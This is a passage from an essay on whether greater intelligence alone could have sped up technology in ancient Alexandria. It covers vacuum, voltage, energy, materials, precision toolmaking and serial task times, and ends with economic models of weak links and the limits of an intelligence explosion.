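That space contains mercury vapour at one or two thousandths of a Torr, plus whatever air and water come off the glass. If the mercury and glass are clean, the free path is perhaps a couple of centimetres, so this vacuum can be hundreds of times better than the one Newman's pump achieved two centuries later. Romans had mercury and blown glass, and Sprengel's pump did not obviously require anything more. A glassblower would have had to learn to make long, narrow tubes and join them without leaks, but the Romans mainly lacked a reason to want a better vacuum.

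Getting electricity into the vacuum would have been harder. Nineteenth-century glassblowers sealed platinum wires into the glass, because platinum and ordinary glass shrink by nearly the same amount as they cool. With most other metals, the joint cracks or leaks. Alexandrian craftsmen had no supply of platinum wire. They could have sealed a copper wire with wax or pitch, but these give off gas. Baglin says plastics and rubber release about a thousand times as much gas as metal, and Roman sealants were probably no better. Even a clean steel tube ten metres long takes a day of pumping to reach 10⁻⁷ millibar, about a ten-billionth of normal air pressure, because water keeps coming off its walls.

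### Finding the voltage

The simple battery from the last section gives about half a volt per pair of discs, so Cockcroft's 300,000 volts would have taken about 600,000 pairs. People raised the voltage with coils instead. William Sturgeon made an electromagnet in the 1820s, and in 1831 Michael Faraday found that a changing current in one coil drives a current in another. If the second coil has a thousand times as many turns, it gives roughly a thousand times the voltage.

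The turns of a coil have to be insulated from one another, so coil-makers wrapped the wire in silk or cotton. Ten thousand turns, each 30 cm around, take three kilometres of wire. Roman jewellers made fine wire, mostly by twisting or hammering thin strips. To make kilometres of it, somebody would have had to pull copper through smaller and smaller holes in a hard plate. This would have been tedious but possible, and a few workers could have wrapped the wire in a season.

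Like Galileo with his first lenses, Cockcroft and Walton could draw on industries that other customers had paid for. Their transformers came from Metropolitan-Vickers, a Manchester company that was developing equipment for Britain's electricity grid at up to 130,000 volts. Their first straight glass cylinders came from petrol pumps, and they could get larger ones because glassmakers produced cylinders as a step in making window glass. Their laboratory was so short of money that Walton spent hours searching a box of rusty screws for usable ones, but it had access to these industries, which did not exist in Alexandria.

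Static electricity offers a cheaper route to high voltage. Around 1930 Robert Van de Graaff built generators in which a moving silk belt carried charge up to a hollow metal sphere. Air starts to conduct when the electric field reaches about 3 million volts per metre, so a smooth sphere of radius r metres can hold at most

V ≈ 3,000,000 × r volts.

A sphere 20 cm across could therefore reach 300,000 volts in dry air. Alexandria had silk from abroad, glass rods for the supports, and coppersmiths who could make the sphere. Damp sea air would drain much of the charge. The native would also first have needed to work out how static electricity behaves, starting from rubbed amber. But such experiments are quick and cheap, so a much better mind might have finished them in a few years.

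A poor vacuum would still have limited the usable voltage, because the remaining gas conducts and the voltage collapses before the particles gain much energy. Even with modern pumps, Cockcroft and Walton needed more than an hour to get their apparatus working again each time they let air in.

A cyclotron would not have needed such high voltages, but it would still have needed a vacuum. For protons in a field of 1 tesla, its voltage has to alternate 15 million times a second. Lawrence produced this alternating voltage with vacuum tubes, so both the power supply and the chamber of his machine depended on earlier vacuum technology.

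### Instruments and the reasons to build them

The history of the electron shows how inadequate equipment can delay a discovery. Heinrich Hertz passed cathode rays between two charged plates and saw no deflection, which suggested that the rays were not charged particles. J. J. Thomson at first got the same result. In a passage from *Elements and Atoms*, he explains that gas left in the tube conducted electricity, which screened the rays from the plates. After he pumped out more of the gas, the rays bent the way negative charges would. In his 1897 lecture *Cathode Rays*, Thomson traced the subject back to Julius Plücker, whose experiments in the 1850s depended on Geissler's vacuums.

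A cleverer Hertz might have suspected the gas. He would still have needed a better vacuum to find out.

Later discoveries depended on these tubes too. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with cathode rays. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896 while following up Röntgen's work. Radioactive materials then gave Rutherford the fast particles with which he found the nucleus. Before that, nobody knew there was a nucleus to aim at. Even with a working proton beam, the native would not have known to point it at lithium, a metal that chemists discovered only in 1817.

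However, people can build the early devices without knowing where they will lead. Röntgen wasn't looking for X-rays, and Redhead notes that for two centuries people used vacuum pumps partly for entertainment. A curious Alexandrian might have electrified an evacuated tube to see what happened. Each discovery depends on someone building the previous instrument and noticing something odd in it, which slows the sequence but doesn't rule out an early start.

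### Would smarter physicists "know nothing new"?

Kelly applies his argument against "thinkism" to particle physics. He says people have to build very large and complex structures to learn what happens to subatomic particles. He writes that even if the smartest physicists were a thousand times smarter, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new".

Physicists made some discoveries about particles without an accelerator. In 1932, James Chadwick discovered the neutron using particles from a radioactive source, and Carl Anderson discovered the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, in cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Paul Dirac's theory had already predicted the positron. John Cockcroft also learned something new from George Gamow's theory about what an accelerator would do before he built one.

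Physicists can also get more out of measurements they already have. Slashdot, a news site, quotes the particle physicist Mark Thomson as saying that researchers now get better results from their existing LHC data than they had expected ten years earlier to get from twenty times as much. He gives AI much of the credit. This is good evidence that better analysis can replace some experiments, but it only partly answers Kelly, because somebody had to build the collider to get the data.

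A narrower version of Kelly's claim is more convincing. Several theorists proposed what became known as the Higgs boson in 1964, but nobody could confirm that it existed until the LHC produced it in 2012. Many theorists also expected the LHC to find other new particles, because one number in the accepted theory seemed unnaturally small, but it has not found them so far. A far better mind might have doubted that argument, but it could not have ruled the particles out by thought alone. As with the falling apple, theories that differ only at distances nobody has probed all fit the same observations.

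*Think Twice* suggests another way round Kelly's problem: designing experiments that use as little matter as possible. The early history of accelerators partly supports this. Lawrence's machine, with a 28 cm magnet, gave protons several times the energy that Cockcroft and Walton's 4.5-metre apparatus did, because he had a better idea for using the voltage. A smarter physicist might find more ways to use less material. Cosmic rays can also replace an accelerator for some purposes, since some have far more energy than the LHC's protons, but the most energetic ones are rare and nobody can choose where they land.

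### How far the native could have got

By the lag test, Cockcroft and Walton's machine was limited by the available means. Gamow's theory arrived in 1928, the grid transformers were just as new, and the machine split lithium four years later. A genius born in 1900 could have saved perhaps a year or two. A genius in Alexandria could have saved more time, because vacuum pumps went so long without improvement, but would also have had far more to build. Even starting with Geissler's pump and helped by growing electrical and glass industries, physicists took 77 years to split lithium. One working life in Alexandria would almost certainly have been too short for that, and building the LHC would have been impossible.

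The early steps, however, all seem within the native's reach: a static generator, a weak battery, a crude piston pump and an upside-down tube of mercury. The native might even have combined the generator with the mercury tube. In 1752 the English experimenter William Watson described a glass tube bent into an arch, with each leg standing in its own bowl of mercury and a vacuum at the top. The two columns of mercury carried the electricity in, so the tube needed no platinum seals. When Watson electrified it, an arc of light filled the vacuum.

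That tube accelerated electrons, so on a very generous definition it was a particle accelerator, though neither Watson nor anyone else at the time knew that. The native would have seen a strange light too, and might have brought a lodestone close to see whether the light moved. A strong enough lodestone could have shifted it slightly, which would have been a clue that electricity and magnetism are connected, some seventeen centuries before Ørsted found one.

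## Physical limits that intelligence does not remove

A person rubbing glass can light up a tube like Watson's. CERN's accelerators are at the other extreme. CERN's *Energy* puts the laboratory's electricity use in 2024 at 1,290 gigawatt-hours, or 1.29 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), with the LHC taking about 55 percent. A labourer who delivers 75 watts for 8 hours a day on 300 days a year supplies

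0.075 kW × 8 h × 300 = 180 kWh.

Matching CERN would therefore take 1.29 billion/180, or about 7.2 million labourers, even with no generator losses. That is probably more than the population of Roman Egypt.

### Muscle, water and wood

Animals and water power would have reduced the number of labourers needed. The wattages in this table are rough, and comparing them understates the water wheel's advantage because it can also run at night.

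| Source | Useful power | Energy in a 300-day year | Number needed to match CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourer, 8 hours a day | 75 W | 180 kWh | 7.2 million |
| Donkey, 8 hours a day | 150 W | 360 kWh | 3.6 million |
| Ox, 8 hours a day | 300 W | 720 kWh | 1.8 million |
| Water wheel, day and night | 2,000 W | 14,400 kWh | 90,000 |

Ninety thousand water wheels would be less implausible than seven million labourers, but water wheels need falling water, and the land around Alexandria is flat. Before electric cables, nobody could carry the power far from the stream.

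Wood holds much more energy. A kilogram of dry wood gives about 4 kWh of heat, nearly as much energy as a labourer delivers in a week. The difficulty is turning heat into motion. The best that any engine can do is to convert a fraction

1 − T₂/T₁

of its heat into motion, where T₁ is the temperature at which it takes in heat and T₂ the temperature at which it gives off the rest, both counted from absolute zero (−273°C). For steam at 150°C and surroundings at 30°C, the limit is 1 − 303/423, or 28 percent. The first practical steam engines, in the eighteenth century, managed about 1 percent.

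At 1 percent engine efficiency, powering CERN would require burning 32 million tonnes of wood a year. If a hectare of woodland grows five tonnes a year, that would require about 65,000 square kilometres of forest, and Egypt had few trees. At 25 percent efficiency, the same electricity would require 1.3 million tonnes of wood and 2,600 square kilometres of forest. Greater intelligence could therefore in principle cut fuel use by a factor of 25 through better engine design, but could hardly cut it further with steam at that temperature.

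Better ideas can also reduce the energy a task needs. Much of the LHC's electricity is used to cool its magnets to about −271°C, where they carry current without resistance. CERN says that because the magnets have no resistance, the LHC uses about as much energy as the collider it replaced, even though its particles have dozens of times more energy.

Energy was a much smaller problem for the earlier instruments. Making a telescope takes some charcoal for the glass and the mould. Cockcroft and Walton's 1932 beam carried at most about ten millionths of an ampere, which at 300,000 volts is 3 watts. Their pumps and transformers used far more, but a few dozen labourers could have powered the whole laboratory if they had had the machinery to turn.

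### Ores, furnaces and missing elements

Greater intelligence does not change where ores are. Alexandria had to import tin and mercury, and Roman miners got much of both from Spain, more than 3,000 km away. A more intelligent person might have worked out some geology and learned which rocks were worth digging, but someone would still have had to go and look for them. Ore quality also sets a minimum amount of work. If a rock is 1 percent copper, miners have to dig and crush at least 100 kg of it for every kilogram of metal.

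Better ideas could partly overcome the limit that furnace temperature set on ancient ironworking. A charcoal furnace with good bellows reaches about 1,200 to 1,400°C, while pure iron melts at 1,538°C. But iron that has absorbed about 4 percent carbon melts at around 1,150°C, and Chinese foundries were casting it by the fifth century BCE. Roman smiths had hot enough fires for this, but they lacked a tall furnace that kept the iron in contact with hot charcoal for long enough. They also had no use for the brittle metal it would have produced.

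Later engineers worked around even harder limits. Tungsten, the metal in light-bulb filaments, melts at 3,422°C, far above the temperature of any charcoal fire, but this limits only methods that melt the metal. Around 1910 William Coolidge made tungsten wire without melting it, by pressing powder into bars, heating them with an electric current until the grains joined, and hammering and drawing the bars while hot.

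The elements that nobody had isolated by 100 CE differ in the same way. Romans made brass by heating copper with zinc ore, but they rarely if ever made zinc as a metal. Charcoal removes the oxygen from the ore only at about 1,000°C, and zinc boils at 907°C, so the metal comes off as a vapour and burns. Medieval Indian smelters solved this by heating the ore in closed clay vessels and letting the vapour condense in a cooler part below. The native had clay and charcoal, and would have needed only to notice that vapour was escaping.

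Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, but it binds oxygen so strongly that charcoal can remove the oxygen only at around 2,000°C, and at that temperature much of the metal combines with the carbon. Chemists first obtained aluminium in the 1820s using potassium, which itself required a large battery. A genius in Alexandria could not have made usable aluminium by designing a better charcoal furnace, and would have had to develop batteries first.

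### Parts more accurate than the tools that made them

There must be some method of making accurate things from inaccurate ones, even though precision seems to be something people have to inherit. If a lathe could only copy its own errors into whatever it cut, making an accurate lathe would require another accurate lathe, and nobody could have made the first one. The simplest example of such a method is the one for making a flat plate, which machinists need as a reference for nearly everything else.

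Lens-grinders knew that rubbing two surfaces together makes them either spherical or flat. Two surfaces can fit perfectly without being flat, because a slight dome matches a slight hollow, but a maker can ensure flatness by using a third plate. Holtzapffel's *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers* gives the procedure, which starts with three iron castings filed roughly flat.

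1. Smear plate A thinly with red pigment and oil and rub plate B against it. The colour comes off on the high spots. Scrape these down on both plates and repeat until A and B touch all over. At this stage one may still be a dome and the other a hollow.

2. Fit plate C to A in the same way, changing only C. If A is hollow, B and C are now both domes.

3. Put B and C together. Two domes touch only in the middle, so one plate rocks or spins on the other. Scrape equal amounts off both until they match.

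4. Try A against one of them. If it doesn't fit, choose the two plates that seem to have the same error, correct those two equally, and test them with the third. Continue until each plate fits both of the others.

A little algebra shows why the plates must then be flat. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfect plane at matching points. Two plates fit face to face if a bump on one meets an equal hollow in the other, so a perfect fit between all three means

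a + b = 0, a + c = 0, b + c = 0.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2a = 0, and b and c must be zero as well. (Three plates with the same slight twist can also pass the test, but turning one of them by 90 degrees exposes this.)

The accuracy comes from comparing the plates, so the scraper can be crude as long as it takes off a little at a time. Joseph Whitworth, an English toolmaker who made the method famous in the 1830s, said that earlier makers planed their plates and then ground them, and that the results "were never true" (Grace's Guide, *Joseph Whitworth*). Scraping let him remove only the spots that the colour marked. He probably did not invent the use of three plates, since Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* says he was following Henry Maudslay, his former employer.

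*The testing of plane surfaces* calls the three-plate method, or triplicate working, the only way to make a true plane from scratch. That is slightly too strong, because a pool of still mercury is very flat away from its edges, although a casting can't be rubbed against it. Alexandria had the materials and tools for the three-plate method, so the missing part was the idea. Bronze or stone could replace the iron, and red ochre, olive oil and a small steel scraper were easy to get.

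Making a flat metal plate was also slow. Holtzapffel says the maker has to repeat the whole cycle of comparisons several times, with increasing care, since taking too much off one point means lowering the rest of the surface to match. If each cycle halves the error and takes two weeks, reducing the error from 1 mm to a thousandth of a millimetre takes ten cycles, or twenty weeks. A more intelligent maker would learn more from each pattern of red spots and might need fewer cycles, but somebody would still have to scrape the metal. Once a workshop has one true plate, copying it is much easier than making the first.

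Dividing a circle into equal parts allows a similar correction, because the divisions must add up to one full turn, whatever their individual errors. Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument-maker, wanted a machine to mark the scales of navigators' instruments. According to *Jesse Ramsden* in Grace's Guide, he started in 1760 and finished a first version in about 1766, with errors of up to 3 arcseconds. Dissatisfied, he had a second by 1774, with a claimed error of less than 1 arcsecond. At the rim of its 45-inch wheel, an arcsecond is about 3 thousandths of a millimetre. As far as anyone knows, he made the wheel with hand-held tools on a wooden lathe.

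The wheel had 2,160 teeth that meshed with a long screw. Each turn of the screw moved the wheel by one tooth, or a sixth of a degree, and a dial on the screw divided that turn into sixty steps of 10 arcseconds. The screw touched several teeth at once, which reduced the error from any slightly misplaced tooth.

The wheel also needed a screw of exactly the right pitch. In *Description of an Engine for Dividing Mathematical Instruments* (1777), Ramsden explains that he measured the wheel and found he needed a thread about 1 percent coarser than that of his existing guide-screw. He had no pattern for such a screw, so he calculated the gear ratio he needed and connected the guide-screw to the new one through gears with 198 and 200 teeth, which increased the pitch by a factor of 200/198.

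Ramsden's machine could divide a sextant in about half an hour. But Ramsden, one of the best craftsmen in Europe, took some fourteen years to develop it, including the time he spent on a version he rejected.

In a screw-cutting lathe, a master screw moves the cutting tool along the work, so any error in the master is copied into the new screw. Around 1800, Maudslay made master screws without having one to copy, as Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay* describes. He pressed a slanted knife against a turning rod of hardwood or soft metal, and the knife cut its own spiral path. He then used these soft screws as temporary masters for cutting steel ones.

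To correct the remaining errors, Maudslay sometimes drove the tool from two screws at once. According to *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, he joined their nuts with a bar and attached the tool to its middle, so the tool moved by the average of the two nuts' movements. If one nut was 0.10 mm ahead and the other 0.06 mm behind, the tool would be only 0.02 mm ahead. After "great perseverance" he produced an excellent brass screw about seven feet long.

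The lathe alone would not have achieved this. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw* points out that Maudslay's machine could only transfer the accuracy its maker had built into it, because nothing in nature forces its slides to run parallel to the turning work. It describes an older lathe from a German manuscript as better in this respect, because that lathe's geometry naturally produces a true cylinder. So precision has to be inherited when a machine copies, but not when a method compares several imperfect things and cancels their errors.

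Grace's Guide says that slide lathes required "no great ingenuity" and that what counted was whether the maker could build one accurately enough, but reaching that accuracy took a good deal of ingenuity. Someone in the ancient world who understood how errors cancel could have started the same way with bronze, though steel would perhaps have been the main obstacle. Even then, they would have had to make each improved screw before using it to make the next.

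Machine tools helped to improve themselves, which makes them a natural comparison for an intelligence explosion. People used lathes to make better lathes, until machines worked far more precisely than any human hand. By 1851 Whitworth had exhibited a measuring machine that could in theory detect a millionth of an inch, about the width of a hundred atoms. But the improvement did not become infinitely fast or infinitely precise. Heat makes metal expand, vibration shakes it, and a surface cannot be smoother than its atoms.

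The comparison with machining shows that self-improvement can reach a limit, but not how far away the limit on intelligence is. In machining, the limit was thousands of times finer than a good craftsman could work by hand. The comparison is also incomplete, because a better lathe didn't make the engineer who designed the next one any cleverer. An AI that improved its own intelligence would be improving the designer as well, though someone would still have to make any new hardware its designs needed.

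### Steps that have to wait

Some physical work takes a minimum time for reasons of physics. Heat needs a time of roughly

t ≈ L²/D

to spread through a thickness L, where D is about 0.5 square millimetres per second for glass. For a piece 1 cm thick this is a few minutes, for 10 cm between five and six hours, and for a metre about three weeks. Glassmakers have to cool thick pieces even more slowly to avoid cracks. In the 1930s the American company Corning took about ten months to cool the disc for the five-metre telescope mirror at Palomar in California. A clever designer can reduce this by using less glass, and Corning did so by giving the disc a ribbed back. But no one can hurry the heat out of a given thickness of glass without risking the disc.

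The time crops take to grow also limits progress. Someone breeding flax for longer fibres, for instance, gets about one trial a year, so ten generations take about ten years. They can sow more fields and choose the best parents from more plants, but each generation has to grow and produce seed before they can sow the next.

These waits are what Kelly calls calendar time, and how much they add up to depends on which tasks have to follow one another. Suppose the native wants a mercury vacuum pump and has to get through four tasks:

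| Task | Physical time | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Ship mercury from Spain | 6 months | Nothing |
| Build a better glass furnace | 3 months | Nothing |
| Train glassblowers to make long narrow tubes | 36 months | The furnace |
| Build and test thirty pumps, one a week | 7 months | The mercury and the glassblowers |

The tasks take 52 months when done one after another. If an ordinary inventor also spends 60 months thinking between them, the project takes 112 months. A mind that thinks infinitely fast would still need the 52 months for the tasks, so it would finish in just under half the time.

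Only some of the work can be done in parallel. The mercury can be shipped while builders work on the furnace, but the furnace, the training and the pumps must follow one another, which takes 3 + 36 + 7 = 46 months. Unless someone finds a way to shorten one of those three tasks, this is the minimum, however many ships and workers the native hires.

A better mind might find a faster method. If the native recruited experienced glassblowers and designed a jig that made the tubes easier to draw, eighteen months of training might be enough, which would reduce the minimum to 28 months. Physical work can therefore be shortened, but each saving requires a particular change in how people do it.

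Trials can sometimes run at the same time too. The glassworker can give each of the 1,000 possible explanations for cloudy glass a different ten-digit number made of zeros and ones, and design each of ten melts to reveal one digit of the correct explanation's number. With ten furnaces, all the melts can run at once. This works only if someone can list all the explanations beforehand. In the pump example, each design tries to fix a leak found in the previous one, so thirty workshops could not finish the job in a week.

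Even at these minimum times, a long chain of projects could easily take longer than a working life. If building an electronic computer in Alexandria required twenty such projects, each dependent on the last, they would take at least 77 years at 46 months each, or 47 years at 28 months. Both are longer than the native's forty working years. Ten projects would take about 38 or 23 years. Nobody knows how many would be necessary, and the number would depend partly on how many historical steps a better mind could skip.

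### Who would do the work

If eight in ten people work on the land, each specialist needs the surplus from four farm workers. Feeding CERN's 7.2 million labourers would take nearly 29 million farm workers. Together they would number 36 million, perhaps every working adult in the Roman Empire. Feeding the twenty craftsmen who might have built a copy of Zuse's Z1 would take only eighty farm workers.

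Farming is also where greater intelligence might have helped most. If better ploughs, harnesses or crop rotations cut the share of people working on farms from 80 to 75 percent, the share free for other work would rise from 20 to 25 percent, an increase of a quarter. But the native would not automatically get any of these extra workers. Landowners might keep the extra grain, the state might use it to feed soldiers, or the population might grow until it consumed the surplus.

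Specialists also take a long time to train. Whitworth started in his uncle's cotton mill at fourteen and learned to make and repair every machine there. He then spent twelve years in other people's workshops, including those of Maudslay and of Clement, Babbage's engineer, before opening his own at thirty. Alexandria had good metalworkers but no workshops like these, so the native would have had to train the first teachers.

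A patron can pay for work and help it spread. Britain's Commissioners of Longitude, who rewarded improvements in navigation, paid Ramsden £615 for the rights to his dividing engine and a full written description of it. He also had to spend two years teaching up to ten other instrument-makers. But according to Grace's Guide, very few craftsmen had the skill, patience and materials to copy the engine. A governor in Alexandria could have funded and ordered such work, but nobody had the skill to do it.

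The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster without using anyone else's work. As a student in London, he bought one for £3.94, took it apart and counted 404 pieces. According to *How to make a toaster* (Usborne, 2009), his rules were that his own toaster had to look and work like the one from the shop, and that he had to make it entirely by himself, starting from raw materials.

Thwaites got his iron ore from a mine in Gloucestershire and tried to smelt it with a fifteenth-century method, using a chimney pot and a leaf blower. The resulting lump was magnetic but shattered when he hammered it. He then switched to microwave ovens and wore out three. BP would not let him collect crude oil for the plastic, and his substitute made from potatoes fell apart, so he melted down plastic rubbish. He extracted copper from mine water with mains electricity. The nearest nickel mine he could find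 was in Siberia, so he melted Canadian coins for the metal.

Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009) reports that Thwaites's toaster took nine months and 2,000 miles of travel to make, and cost £1,187.54. That is about 300 times the price of the toaster he copied. His version had 28 parts and five materials. When he first plugged it in, it worked for about half a second before the heating element melted.

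Thwaites had microwaves, mains electricity and an online marketplace, so his result overstates what one person could make alone in the ancient world. But the failure of his first furnace makes smelting look harder than it was. Roman smelters regularly made usable iron, and he failed because he was a beginner. Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* quotes him as saying that he would probably have succeeded with a few more attempts. The native could also have bought iron from someone who knew how to make it.

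In *I, Pencil*, Read (1958) argues that people can get even a pencil only by buying one. He traces an ordinary American pencil back to cedar from the west coast, graphite from Ceylon, clay from Mississippi and wax from Mexico, and then to the saws, ships, railways and coffee that went into supplying them. He says that millions of people contribute, that no single person knows how to make the whole pencil, and that nobody directs the work. Each person does a small job in exchange for other goods, and many have no interest in pencils. Read founded an American free-market organisation and wrote the essay mainly to argue that governments should not try to direct production.

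His claim is true of that pencil at that price, made in a factory with $4 million of buildings and machinery, but much less true of pencils in general. In the sixteenth century, people in the north of England sawed sticks of natural graphite and wrapped them in string or wood, which one person could do in an afternoon. Thwaites was copying a toaster from a shop, but he could have toasted bread on a fork. The native would need only as many people as it takes to make the simplest version that works.

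The markets Read describes would also help the native, who could get Spanish mercury without understanding mining or sailing because merchants already brought it to Alexandria for other customers. But markets would not supply a material that nobody else wanted. No merchant stocked germanium, and the native could not have ordered it from people who did not know it existed.

### Nature's limits and the workshop's

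A limit is physical if a civilisation with unlimited time and equipment would still face it. Examples include the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, the speed at which heat spreads through a given material and the size of atoms. The shortage of glassblowers, the cost of copper wire and the lack of an accurate screw instead depended on what people had made and learned by 100 CE, and later people of ordinary intelligence overcame them.

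The native would seldom have reached the first kind of limit, the kind set by nature. A Roman plate could have been made far flatter before atoms mattered, and the Romans had no engines that the laws of heat could limit. Limits of nature also often apply only to a particular method of reaching a goal. For example, engineers got past the voltage limit of open air by putting their machines in tanks of compressed gas, which withstands stronger electric fields.

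The LHC uses far more energy than the physical minimum needed to accelerate its protons. When the ring is full, its two beams carry about 200 kWh, only slightly more than one labourer delivers in a year, and the protons cannot reach their full energy with less. The rest of CERN's 1.29 billion kWh goes into repeated fills, refrigeration, magnets, pumps, other accelerators, computers and losses, and engineers can reduce many of these. CERN says that the number of collisions the LHC delivered per unit of electricity tripled between its start and 2018, and it projects a further fourfold improvement after the next upgrade.

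## Intelligence as one bottleneck among many

In Alexandria, a shortage of skilled people and accurate tools would have stopped the native long before any law of nature did. Critics of the intelligence explosion think that several inputs likewise limit technological progress in general, so a huge increase in intelligence alone would achieve much less than people expect.

Vinding describes the disagreement using two models. In Model 1, individual cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological progress. Once machines surpass people at enough cognitive tasks, that bottleneck disappears and the economy starts to double every few months or weeks. In Model 2, cognitive ability is an important bottleneck, but so are energy, materials and manufacturing equipment. Machines overtake people at one skill after another over many decades, and growth continues roughly as before.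 Vinding puts Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom close to Model 1, and Naam and Chollet close to Model 2. He favours Model 2, and thinks there is less than a 20 percent chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year.

The models combine claims that can be held separately. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations spread across the economy, so no single AI project is likely to outgrow the rest of the world. That sounds like Model 2, but Hanson also expects that an economy of AIs could grow far faster than today's. Someone can think that intelligence is one bottleneck among many and still expect explosive growth, if they think the machines can supply the other inputs too.

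Naam's main example of the second view, in a passage Vinding quotes, is the chip-maker Intel. Intel's engineers use computers to design its next processors. Faster processors let them run more detailed simulations and hand more of the design work to software, which helps them design even faster processors. Despite this self-improvement, Intel's growth slowed in percentage terms as the company got bigger, and so did Google's.

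Yudkowsky points out that people could never use their inventions to speed up their own neurons, so Intel's engineers didn't think any faster as their chips improved. Suppose chip speeds double every two years, and the designers then start running on the chips they design. After a first doubling in two years, the next would take one year, then six months, then three months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

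That calculation assumes that designing chips takes only thought. If thinking takes 30 percent of the two years, and the rest goes to building equipment, making test chips and measuring them, a doubling will still take at least 16.8 months, however fast the thinking becomes.

### How much faster thinking can help

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967, and it is now known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a project's time goes into thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

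1/((1 − f) + f/s).

If thinking takes 30 percent of a project's time (f = 0.3), thinking ten times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1.37, and even infinitely fast thinking speeds it up only by a factor of 1/0.7 = 1.43. If thinking takes 90 percent of the time, the maximum speedup is a factor of ten. In pure mathematics, the maximum might be far higher.

The law assumes that the other work stays the same. A mind that thinks better, as well as faster, would change that work by choosing experiments more carefully. If the 70 percent consists of trials, and the better mind needs only a quarter as many, the project takes 17.5 percent of the original time even if each trial is as slow as before. That is 5.7 times faster, well beyond the supposed maximum.

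Economists use a more general formula, which allows one input to make up for a shortage of another. Let I be intelligence and M everything else, such as materials, tools and labour. With equal weights, output is

Y = (½I^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

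Y = 2/(1/I + 1/M).

If I and M both start at 1, output is 1. As I grows indefinitely, 1/I approaches 0 and output approaches 2, so more intelligence can at most double output. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when half the time is spent thinking. If the elasticity is 1 or more, output has no such limit.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Output with a million times the intelligence | Ceiling |
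|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

Nobody knows what "100 times the intelligence" would mean, so the figures are only an illustration. But they show that two people who agree that intelligence is half of what matters can still disagree enormously about what more of it would do.

### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the formula to a whole economy, with many tasks in place of two inputs. When the elasticity is below 1, they describe the tasks as "weak links", because the tasks that people and machines do worst limit total output. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, for example, but power stations have improved only modestly and face the limit on heat engines. Growth then depends mostly on tasks that are essential but hard to improve,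 like power generation.

They also consider a superintelligence directly, by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. Suppose an AI improves its own cognitive ability A at a rate of

dA/dt = A^(1+φ),

where φ measures whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. If A starts at 1 and φ is 0.5, ability becomes infinite after two units of time. If φ is −0.5, ability has only quadrupled by then, and it is growing half as fast in percentage terms as it was at the start.

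Even infinite cognitive ability need not produce infinite output if physical tasks are essential. In one version of the model, the AI also speeds up invention in physical tasks, and output explodes. In another, physical productivity has a fixed maximum, so output can't explode. The algebra doesn't show which version is right.

Aghion and colleagues add that good ideas may become harder to find. A smarter AI would be a better fisherman, they say, but "it would not change what is in the pond". They accept that research also slows because humans need ever longer to learn what is already known, and that this may not apply to an AI, which might take in much more of it.

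Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much weak links have mattered in the United States. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth therefore came from giving more tasks to machines. They calculate that 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. To find out which tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT's research tool. They call this measurement "heroic" and warn that the numbers may change.

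They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until about 2060, because the last few tasks that need people have to be automated first. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a simpler illustration. Someone with a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

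According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), weak links are the main reason the two groups' forecasts differ so much. The optimists mostly expect machines to take over the weak links sooner than economists do. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

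### What is the elasticity?

Nobody has measured how easily intelligence substitutes for everything else, so economists borrow estimates for a different pair of inputs, capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in a review they cite, though they also cite newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7.

They also point to the share of American business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. This fits an elasticity below 1, which implies that an input's share of income should fall as the input becomes abundant.

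The fall is surprisingly small, though. If computing had become a thousand times more plentiful relative to everything else and computers had kept doing the same tasks, an elasticity of 0.95 would account for the fall, while 0.3 would have reduced the share almost to zero. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the small fall because computers also took over new tasks, which raised their share. But this means we can't tell from the share alone whether the elasticity is close to 0.3 or 1.

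The exact number matters a great deal when machines can do most of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that research could speed up if computing were unlimited but people still had to do some of the work. If machines can do a fraction α of the tasks, the ceiling is

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the same people would achieve without machines. It is higher than in the model with two inputs because people can leave the tasks that machines have taken over and concentrate on the rest.

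| Share of research tasks machines can do | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 2,200 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 10,000 times | 4.6 million times |

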